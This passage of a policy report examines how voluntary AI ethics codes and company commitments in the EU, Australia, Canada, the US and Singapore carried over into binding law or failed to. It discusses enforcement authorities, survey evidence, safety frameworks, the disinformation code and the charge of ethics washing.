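| One named, or a bill or announcement pending | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
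| None named | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The true number of finished arrangements may be eight. On 6 August the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*), although a 2025 Danish law had given the role to the Agency for Digital Government. Perhaps that law covered only the parts of the Act already in force. In March the Commission listed contact points for only eight countries (Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*), and three of those were awaiting final domestic approval, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

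A government can name an authority without funding it. The Act requires governments to give these authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources, and to report on those resources to the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's table covers appointments but not budgets, so at most nine could have been both named and funded as of June, and the real number is probably lower.

Governments have mostly chosen existing regulators. Italy picked its cybersecurity agency, Lithuania its communications regulator, and Ireland 15 bodies. Finland's list includes the agencies for energy, transport and medicines. These organisations know how to inspect a firm, handle a complaint and defend a fine in court, but they learned this under telecoms, product safety and other laws.

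Ethics bodies from the voluntary period have rarely become enforcers. Slovakia set up a standing commission on the ethics and regulation of AI in 2020, but a draft law would give market surveillance mainly to an Office for Digital Integrity. Belgium has an ethics advisory council on data and AI, but its government expects the postal and telecoms regulator to do most of the enforcement. This makes sense, because a committee of part-time advisers has no inspectors or legal department.

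Malta is an exception. Its Digital Innovation Authority opened in 2018 and offered voluntary certification of new technologies, including AI. The Authority is now both the lead market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, so officials who ran a voluntary scheme will supervise a compulsory one. Spain has instead created a new AI agency, and Poland has proposed one. Spain's dates from 2023, after the Commission proposed the Act, so it was part of the preparation for binding rules.

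### The regulators Australia and Canada plan

Australia's proposed regulator would have to interpret both incident reports and independent evaluations of models. The AI Safety Institute is the obvious source of staff and methods for the evaluations. The government had already said in July that its consumer safety priorities for AI would build on the institute, according to a release on Anthony Albanese's website.

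But ministers announced the institute only in November 2025, and it had been working for less than a year when officials told it about the Medicare breach. It can give the regulator contacts with the British and other institutes and some people who understand models, but it has no record of enforcement. For people with that experience, the government would have to recruit from bodies such as the privacy, competition and online safety regulators, which have taken large technology companies to court.

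Canada would give the work to a body with much broader duties. The planned Canadian Digital Safety Commission would oversee private-sector privacy and implement a new social media law (Nichols (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). Unlike the existing privacy regulator, it could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, promised "billions of dollars in fines". A company would need annual revenue of about C$67 billion for a 3% fine to reach C$2 billion, so the threat applies only to the very largest companies.

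The commission would take its subject and probably many of its staff from privacy regulation. The lapsed AI bill would have created a separate AI and Data Commissioner within the industry department. Canada's most experienced AI officials would remain at the Treasury Board, where they oversee government departments, and at the safety institute, which does research. To question a company about an automated hiring tool, the new commission would have to draw on their expertise or develop its own.

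## What companies did under voluntary commitments, and what the law took over

When Australia's and Canada's planned regulators first question a company about its AI, they will find whatever procedures it set up when nobody could force it to. Researchers have measured those procedures by asking companies what they do or by reading what companies publish, and neither method lets them observe the procedures directly.

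### What Australian organisations report

The research firm Fifth Quadrant has surveyed Australian organisations on responsible AI since 2021, and the National AI Centre sponsors the work. The latest full edition, *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI, using a 15-minute online questionnaire in April and May 2025. All worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that used AI or were introducing it. The government had published its ten voluntary guardrails seven months earlier.

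The questionnaire covers 45 practices, such as naming the people responsible for a system. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has implemented and one for each it plans to implement. Fifth Quadrant converts the points into a score out of 100. The average was 43, one point lower than in 2024. Seven months is a short time, and the survey included more newcomers to AI, who score lower, so the small fall is no evidence that the guardrails failed.

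The score is generous, though, because an organisation that planned all 45 practices and had implemented none would score 50, which is above average and in the band Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing". The number of practices in use is a better guide. Fifth Quadrant gives a range for this number in each of its four bands, and weighting the ranges by the size of the bands gives an average of about 14 of the 45.

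Respondents were also more confident than their own answers justified. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), 58% were highly confident that they had ways for people to control their AI, but only 23% reported implementing specific oversight measures. The gap between confidence and implementation was 33 points for testing and monitoring, and 27 points each for accountability and for people's ability to contest decisions. Respondents reported both their confidence and their practices, and nobody checked the answers, so actual implementation could be lower still.

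Fifth Quadrant later put its questionnaire online so that any organisation could score itself. Nearly 250 did, and they averaged 44. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* takes the close match with the survey average as a sign that 44 is a fair picture of the country. But the self-scored results were more spread out, with 31% of organisations in the lowest band and 21% in the highest, against 17% and 12% in the survey. These organisations had also chosen to take the test, so they may not be typical.

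Of the organisations surveyed, 53% had engaged their leadership on responsible AI and 45% had set up a risk or governance committee. Only 20% had robust processes to notice when a live system drifted or caused unexpected harm, and 21% had a way for the public to seek redress. A future inspector would find minutes and policies at about half of these organisations, but evidence of how a system performed after launch at only about a fifth.

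### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights, label AI-generated images and audio, and report publicly on what their models could do. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

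Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

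The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple scored 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies' good behaviour came more from existing practices than from the pledges.

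Some of the detailed results need care:

- **Labelling of AI content** had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies made no image or audio models and so passed automatically. The average for the other eight was 84%.
- **Security of model weights** had the lowest. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits their details, in which 11 companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and no company met all three.
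- **Sharing information with government** counted only if a company passed on non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. But the White House had no system for monitoring the commitments, so outsiders had only public evidence to judge by.

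### Canada's code and the EU's AI Pact

Canada launched its voluntary code for advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023 (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct*, 2023). OECD (2026) lists six intended outcomes, most of which, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight, were familiar from earlier AI principles. Some of the measures under these outcomes were concrete. For example, developers of publicly available systems were to publish a description of the types of data they had trained on and have outsiders audit a system before release.

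By March 2025 the government counted 46 signatories, including the model developer Cohere and the telecoms company Telus. Research institutes and an industry association also signed, though they had few products for the code to govern. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, one of Canada's largest technology companies, publicly refused to support the code and argued that the country needed builders more than referees.

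The code's effects are largely unknown because it doesn't require signatories to report, and no researchers have scored them as Wang and colleagues scored the American ones. Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, intended firms to follow the code until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replaced it. Two months after the launch, the minister proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems to the bill, so the code might well have shaped the law. The bill lapsed, leaving the code in place without the law meant to replace it.

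Through the EU's AI Pact, the European Commission asked organisations to start complying with the AI Act before its deadlines. More than a hundred companies had signed pledges by 25 September 2024 (European Commission, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges*, 2024). Each pledge lists actions, planned or already under way, with a timeline. Every signatory had to commit to a strategy for governing AI, a survey of which of its systems were likely to be high-risk, and AI literacy among staff.

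The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) counts 3,265 organisations in the Pact, of which just over 230, or about 7%, had made pledges. The rest could attend webinars and exchange advice. In its summary of results, the Commission reports that every pledger had "initiated internal processes" on the three commitments and that more than half had gone further. Initiating a process is a low bar that a company could clear with one meeting.

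The Pact affected the law through feedback from its pledgers, which the Commission says informed its proposal to simplify the AI Act. That proposal led to the amending regulation of July 2026, which softened the AI literacy duty, the subject of one of the three compulsory pledges. Companies that prepare early for a law also learn which parts of it to lobby against, but the Commission's summary doesn't describe what the pledgers told it, so a link between the literacy pledge and the softened duty is only a guess.

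### The safety framework, from Seoul to statute

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would test for those risks and keep them below the thresholds. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

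The idea came from the companies. Anthropic published such a document in September 2023, OpenAI did so in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the summit. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, so the other eight had missed a publicly verifiable deadline.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't mention safety frameworks. These entered EU practice through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Act required them to take account of international approaches. The frameworks therefore much more likely came from company practice than from the Act.

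The code is stricter than the Seoul promise in several ways. Signatories must cover four risks: cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must define tiers of risk, justify them and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. They must review the framework at least once a year and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before releasing a model, they also send the office a report applying the framework to that model. They must generally bring in outside evaluators too, unless they can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or that they could not find a qualified evaluator.

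Each company still chooses its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can now challenge its reasons. The public gets less information than it did under the Seoul commitments, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must show the AI Office another way they comply with the Act.

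In the findings at the start of California's SB 53, legislators wrote that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This is unusually strong evidence that a voluntary practice carried over into law, because lawmakers named the practice and gave their reason for making it compulsory.

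Since January 2026, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a significant change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it is following the framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

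No official has to approve the framework, though. The law requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds and uses outside evaluators, but it sets no threshold itself and doesn't require anyone to hire an evaluator. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's law would also allow a clause like this, as long as the company published it.

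New York's RAISE Act follows California's text closely but sets higher penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies still set their own thresholds.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the framework | Everyone | AI Office in full; the public may get a summary | Everyone, with redactions | Everyone, with redactions |
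| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company, with reasons | The company | The company |
| If risks exceed them | No development or deployment | The company must not proceed until risks are acceptable | The company must do what its framework provides | The company must do what its framework provides |
| If the company breaks its word | Bad publicity | Possible fine for breaching the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

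### Did only the checkable promises carry over?

These cases suggest the hypothesis that legislators write into law companies' promises to produce a document someone can check, but not their promises to uphold a value.

California and New York both kept documentation requirements in their frontier AI laws but dropped broader duties concerning harm. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. The governor vetoed it in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which centres on published documents. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version the governor negotiated dropped that ban but kept the requirement for a written framework.

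The 2023 White House commitments follow the same pattern. Companies promised to report on their models' capabilities, and California requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. They also promised to empower trust and safety teams, which neither state's frontier law requires. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies reported on capabilities, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered such teams. This doesn't prove that companies are more faithful to promises to publish documents, because the study gave credit only for public documents. Companies also had a commercial reason to advertise what their models could do.

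Drafters had to rewrite other voluntary principles and promises much more than they did the safety framework. Human oversight was a value in the EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines, and it became Article 14 of the AI Act. Companies promised in Seoul not to release a model whose risks were too high, and the EU code requires signatories to decide whether the risks are acceptable before they proceed. Both became procedures that require a named party to do something at a stated point.

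Even commitments that were easy to check did not always become law. An audit report is as easy to request as a framework, but California's legislators removed a requirement for annual outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. Canada's signatories promised to describe their training data, but this did not become a legal requirement because the bill died.

The evidence supports the hypothesis as a tendency but can't rule out a rival explanation. Legislators may have chosen the framework because it was checkable, or because the industry would fight it least. Large developers were already writing frameworks, so a law that made them continue added little burden, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. An audit or a ban on release would have been a heavier burden, and industry opposition to those measures would explain the results in New York and California as well as checkability does.

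### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored 73% and 67% in Wang and colleagues' study of the earlier commitments, attended the White House lunch but did not sign.

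The accord is one page long and originally had no dates or penalties. Its signatories agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent auditor check that the controls worked, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports (Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026)). They also agreed to prevent their systems from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to.

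Deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Reuters reported them the next day in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, carried by The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

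These promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023. Anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. It will be much harder to find out what the auditor examined, because each company writes the standards for its own controls and the auditor's findings go to the company's board. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and none of the published deadlines is for releasing results.

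If the auditors get real access, the accord would go further than California's law, which only requires a developer to describe its use of outsiders. The signatories also wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A future Congress could point to six companies that had already hired auditors, much as California's legislators pointed to the published frameworks.

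### The disinformation code, from self-reporting to audit

The regulation of online disinformation has moved all the way from voluntary commitments to binding law. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and several other companies signed the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation, promising to cut advertising revenue for disinformation, label political advertisements, act against fake accounts, help users find reliable information and help researchers get data.

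The Commission could make little use of the early reports. Facebook reported that it had disabled about 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, but the figure was global and didn't measure how much disinformation Europeans saw. In its September 2020 assessment, the Commission found that platforms applied the code unevenly across countries, lacked common definitions and had no agreed indicators of results. Researchers still couldn't get enough data to check the platforms' claims.

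The signatories rewrote the code in June 2022. The new version had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and the largest platforms had to report every six months, with figures for each member state. This made the reports comparable, though the companies still compiled the figures themselves. Twitter's first report under the new code contained little data, and the company left the code in May 2023.

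In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators recognised the code under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, with effect from 1 July 2025. The Act already required very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and those audits now also cover the commitments each platform has made under the code. The auditor has access to the platform's data and must give an opinion on whether the platform kept each commitment. The platform then has one month to respond to any recommendations. Breaking a commitment doesn't automatically bring a fine, but the Commission can consider it when judging whether a platform has done enough to reduce its risks, and the Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

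Auditors can establish whether a platform did what it promised, but not whether disinformation declined. Platforms could also promise less, and the largest ones did when they signed up again in early 2025, before the change took effect. They dropped nearly a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022, according to a count by Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin. They cut support for fact-checkers the most. That promise was specific enough for an auditor to test, which may be one reason the companies withdrew it, although several had also lost enthusiasm for fact-checking after the change of government in the United States.

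Companies that left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation could not withdraw from the parts that legislators had written into the Digital Services Act. The code's 2018 signatories had promised to make political advertising more transparent and to help researchers get data. The Act requires very large platforms to keep a searchable archive of their advertisements and to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million, to X (formerly Twitter), which had left the code two and a half years earlier. Two of the three breaches concerned the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and the third concerned X's blue verification badges.

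## Whether voluntary periods delayed binding law

Seven years passed between the platforms' first promises on disinformation and the first fine under the Digital Services Act. Critics of AI ethics suspected early on that companies, and some governments, favoured voluntary codes because they would delay binding law. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe the law a country would have passed without its code. But one can check the reasons ministers gave, the order of events, and whether something else would have stopped the law anyway.

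### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means using the language of ethics to look responsible while avoiding obligations. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that policy makers who could not or would not regulate technology were turning to ethics as the easy option. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for a scandal in which DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

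Wagner also criticised the European Commission, which planned to base its ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he asked why the Commission didn't simply call for applying it to digital technology. Rights that officials rewrite as guidelines become "potential fundamental rights", which nobody can claim in court. He expected the Commission to make them binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly.

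He did not reject ethics frameworks altogether, but set six minimum conditions for a serious one, including early participation by outsiders, independent oversight, and a clear account of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law. The EU's 2019 Guidelines met the participation condition, since the Commission had consulted the public on a draft, but they had no independent oversight.

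Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, wrote when the Guidelines were published that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time, distract the public and delay regulation. He and a colleague had drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The group softened these into "critical concerns". In extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the Guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best text in the world on the subject.

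His account is good evidence that the group weakened its own document, but poorer evidence that this delayed the law. Two years later the Commission proposed a ban on social scoring by public authorities, and a version of that ban is now in force. The AI Act does leave out autonomous weapons, because it excludes military uses. Some of the group's members had a different complaint in 2020, when two of its ethicists wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that many colleagues found the Commission's White Paper too vague and premature. Colleagues who thought the paper came too soon were not accusing the Commission of stalling, though a vague paper can be a way to stall.

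### Two replies

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who was also on the expert group, accepts much of the criticism of companies. In *The End of an Era* (2021), he writes that self-regulation was worth trying alongside legislation, because companies could have prepared for future laws and tested solutions that legislators might later use. In his view, they mostly ignored this opportunity. He cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and the AI ethics council that Google set up and quickly dissolved in 2019. He found the hundreds of AI codes and manifestos that followed embarrassingly empty. He concludes that the law should take over, "the sooner, the better".

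Floridi still credits the period with clarifying problems, raising awareness and giving the AI Act its ethical framework. He had a stake in this judgment because he had sat on panels for both Google and the Commission. He also shows that companies wasted the time, but not that this delayed binding law. It would have done so only if legislators were waiting for the period's results.

The second reply, from Bietti (2020) in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, concerns the critics. She agrees that companies have used ethics to push for deregulation, but thinks the backlash led people to treat moral philosophy as public relations or as a rival to political action. She sees ethics as a way to examine competing policies, including the choice between a law and a code. This is a fair defence of the discipline, and one can accept it and still believe that a particular ethics board existed to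 keep legislators away.

### How firms can stop a law by regulating themselves

Economists had described the suspected mechanism long before AI ethics. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, they compete with the firms for political influence, and the outcome determines how strict the law is. Firms can therefore keep consumers from campaigning by cutting just enough pollution that a law isn't worth the effort.

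Suppose a law would be worth 60 units to the public and the campaign for it would cost 25. If firms do nothing, people campaign and end up 35 ahead. If firms voluntarily provide 35, the law would add only 25, which is what the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up with 35 either way, but the firms avoid the rest of the law's demands and the expense of lobbying against it. If campaigning costs 50 instead, firms need to offer only 10. If it costs more than 60, there is no threat of a law and firms need not offer anything.

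On this account, delay can be harmless, because the public can do as well without the law as with it, and firms do better. Maxwell and colleagues also found support for the mechanism in American data on toxic chemicals. Firms cut their releases more where membership of conservation groups was higher, which the researchers treated as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation.

The example assumes that the public knows what firms have provided. If people believe that firms have provided 35 when they have provided 10, they skip a campaign that would have been worthwhile. AI is closer to this case of a misinformed public, because outsiders judging the White House commitments of 2023 could rely only on the companies' own publications. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a later economic model of boycotts, self-regulation and government rules that also accounts for time. In that model,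 the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

A voluntary scheme can also result from the lack of a binding law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) considers agreements in which a government offers firms modest help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier economists had seen these agreements as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, a government may instead turn to them because political opposition has already made a binding measure impossible. Political opposition would then explain both the weak voluntary scheme and the missing law, and removing the scheme would not produce the law.

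### Do voluntary steps reduce support for regulation?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested part of this mechanism in survey experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. They varied what participants learned about companies' voluntary programmes and then measured support for stricter government regulation. Relatively modest programmes reduced that support in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

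This is the best evidence that pre-emption can work on the people who would have to demand a law, and the result for officials is the most worrying. But participants were answering a questionnaire, without a current scandal or pressure from lobbyists. The study also concerned the environment, where people are used to laws that ban substances. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, another study, notes that scholars had generally not asked whether private schemes change voters' preferences, and names Malhotra and colleagues as an exception.

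The finding about full participation suggests that pre-emption should work best among frontier AI developers. They are few enough for nearly all of them to sign a voluntary commitment, as most did in Seoul in 2024, whereas Canada's code never covered its whole industry. Yet California's legislators cited the companies' safety frameworks as a reason to pass SB 53, because the voluntary reporting was patchy. The frameworks may still have limited how strict the law was, since the version that passed requires little that large developers were not already doing.

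### Two years in Brussels

The claim that voluntary periods delayed binding law is weakest for the European Union. In July 2019, three months after the Guidelines came out, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of becoming Commission president. She took office in December, and in February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper instead of a bill. It proposed the law in April 2021, about 13 months after her deadline. Officials spent some of that time on feedback from the Guidelines' pilot, but they were also consulting on the White Paper and writing a very long law.

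The high-risk duties will start in December 2027, eight years and eight months after the Guidelines, and most of that time falls after the proposal. The voluntary period lasted two years, negotiating the Act took more than three, and the transition period, which legislators had to extend, will last more than three. Companies that wanted to delay regulation benefited more from late standards and unprepared national authorities than from the expert group.

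### Why Canada's bill died

Canada's voluntary code came 15 months after the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and two months later the industry minister proposed making the bill stricter. This suggests that the code was probably not meant to replace the law.

The bill's own problems are enough to explain why it was slow. The industry department introduced it without holding a public consultation on the AI part. The text left the definition of a "high-impact" system, on which most duties depended, to later regulations, and put the enforcer inside the department responsible for promoting the industry. Civil society groups asked the government to withdraw the bill and start again, while companies complained that they couldn't tell whether it covered them. The minister's amendments, which named seven classes of high-impact system, reached the parliamentary committee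 17 months after the bill was introduced.

The government had also put the Act in the same bill as a rewrite of Canada's privacy law. When the committee began voting on clauses in spring 2024, it started with the privacy part and stalled there, largely over a proposed appeals tribunal. It never reached the AI part. That autumn, an unrelated dispute over government documents paralysed the House of Commons.

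Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills. The House can vote to revive such bills in the next session, but an election followed in the spring. The new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada should put less weight on warnings and regulation, and he did not bring the Act back.

The bill died at prorogation, but drafting disputes had delayed it so much that it probably would not have passed in time anyway. Even if the committee had finished quickly, the bill would still have had to go back to the House and then to the Senate. There is no sign that the code slowed the committee, which was arguing about other issues. The code's most plausible influence came later, when the new government could point to it while deciding what to do, since it had 46 signatories and no end date.

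In 2019, in the middle of the ethics period, Canada's Treasury Board imposed binding rules on federal departments without needing a vote in Parliament. With the same principles, Canada moved quickly where one committee of ministers could decide, but failed where a minority government needed the support of other parties.

### Australia's two reversals

Australia's government changed direction twice in less than a year, and the order of events rules out some of the simpler explanations.

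| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Industry minister Ed Husic publishes the voluntary standard and the proposal for mandatory guardrails together |
| January 2025 | Husic says the work is in its final stages; Donald Trump returns to office |
| May 2025 | Labor wins the election; Husic loses his post and Tim Ayres replaces him |
| August 2025 | The Productivity Commission recommends a pause |
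| December 2025 | The National AI Plan sets the guardrails aside |
| July 2026 | The government promises legislation, mainly on data centres |
| September 2026 | The government discloses the Medicare portal breach |
| November 2026 | The government announces duties for frontier developers and a regulator |

Husic did not offer the voluntary standard as a substitute for law. When the Australian government (2024) announced both documents, he said Australians wanted stronger protections and that ministers had listened. Scimex (2024), a science news service, reproduced an official summary that described the standard as giving businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails".

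Husic later blamed Washington, telling ABC News (2026), "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump." Trump and Elon Musk were already attacking Australia over its social media laws, and by his account the government decided to avoid another fight. Ayres replied that the Trump administration had nothing to do with it and pointed to the under-16s social media ban as proof that Australia was willing to regulate large technology companies.

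Both men have an interest in their version, but reporting from the time gives Husic's some support. Riley reported in *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump* in 2025, while Husic was still minister, that the government had paused the guardrails because of the new American administration's direction. The pause came before Ayres took over, so the change of minister can't have caused it. The change probably made the pause permanent, since Husic was the plan's main champion. He had led a two-year consultation on regulating AI, whereas Ayres, asked whether he could guarantee legislation in that term of government, said the framework would take time and the law might need to change.

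In August, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the economic case against the guardrails in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It wanted a pause until officials had reviewed the gaps in existing law. It would accept rules specific to AI only where existing frameworks could not handle a harm and technology-neutral rules were not possible. According to ACS's *AI laws should be a last resort*, the Commission estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. In *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation*, four government sources, two of them ministers, described a similar shift inside the government towards a lighter model based mostly on existing rules.

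The plan followed that advice closely. Its chapter on risk, the Australian government's *Keep Australians safe*, makes existing laws the foundation and leaves AI harms to existing regulators, advised by the new AI Safety Institute. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* puts the institute's funding at A$29.9 million. Further down, the chapter presents voluntary guidance as a way to encourage good practice. When asked that day in *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News* whether he was avoiding hard rules to protect investment, Ayres said no. Kosterit (2026), in *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*, records the Business Council's support for the change.

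The government's main argument against the guardrails was therefore that Australia already had enough law, not that companies were behaving well under the voluntary standard. Privacy law was a weak point in that argument. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, told ABC News that it was "dangerously out of date", and the plan itself noted that the attorney-general was still modernising it. The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision a major reversal. Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, complained that the government had barely explained it.

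The charge of delay fits the earlier years better. In 2021 Santow's commission recommended an AI safety commissioner and a moratorium on some uses of facial recognition until Australia had a proper law. The government did neither and kept relying on its voluntary 2019 principles and existing law. It did not start serious work on AI regulation until mid-2023. We can only guess whether ministers would have acted without the principles, but they would have had less to present as a policy on AI.

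### What changed by November 2026

In June 2026 Ayres was still arguing that an act written that year might not be adequate for 2027, but in July the government promised legislation. Ministers did not learn of the breach until September, so it cannot explain this first step. The July announcement by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, was mostly about infrastructure. Large data centres would be legally required to pay for their own new power supply and connection costs, and to cut their demand when the grid needed it. Technology companies wanted to build in Australia, which gave the government a reason to legislate and some bargaining power.

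On safety, the July policy still followed the December plan. Fraser lists the priorities that ministers published a week after the speech: a digital duty of care, more privacy reform, workplace safety, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and rules for automated decisions by government. All of these extended general law or set rules for government itself, and none was a regulator for frontier developers.

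That regulator appeared only after the breach. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the November measures as the government's response to the incident, and Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, justified compulsory reporting by the need to know at once when AI "goes rogue". A safety rule for AI companies also looked less like defiance of Washington by then, because Trump had signed his own accord with the same companies in September. No minister has given this as a reason, but it would fit Husic's explanation of the earlier retreat.

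The Australian government did not return to the plan it had dropped. Its *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed guardrails for high-risk settings in general, which could have covered an employer using a hiring tool. The new duties will not cover that employer, but they do address Ayres's worry about laws that age quickly, since developers must keep up with changing standards.

### Singapore's decision to wait

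Singapore had no AI bill for the voluntary work to delay. Officials at IMDA said openly in 2023 that they were not planning to regulate AI and wanted to learn more first, so "ethics washing" is the wrong name for the policy.

The Monetary Authority took almost eight years to get from principles to supervisory guidelines, although Canada's banking supervisor did so with much less preparation. During those years, a customer wrongly refused by a bank's model had a right to ask for an explanation only if the bank chose to grant that right.

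Critics of soft law worry that firms will cite voluntary work to argue against supervision, as the fund managers' association did with MindForge. The Monetary Authority could go ahead anyway because it didn't need to persuade a parliament.

### Elections, trade and public incidents

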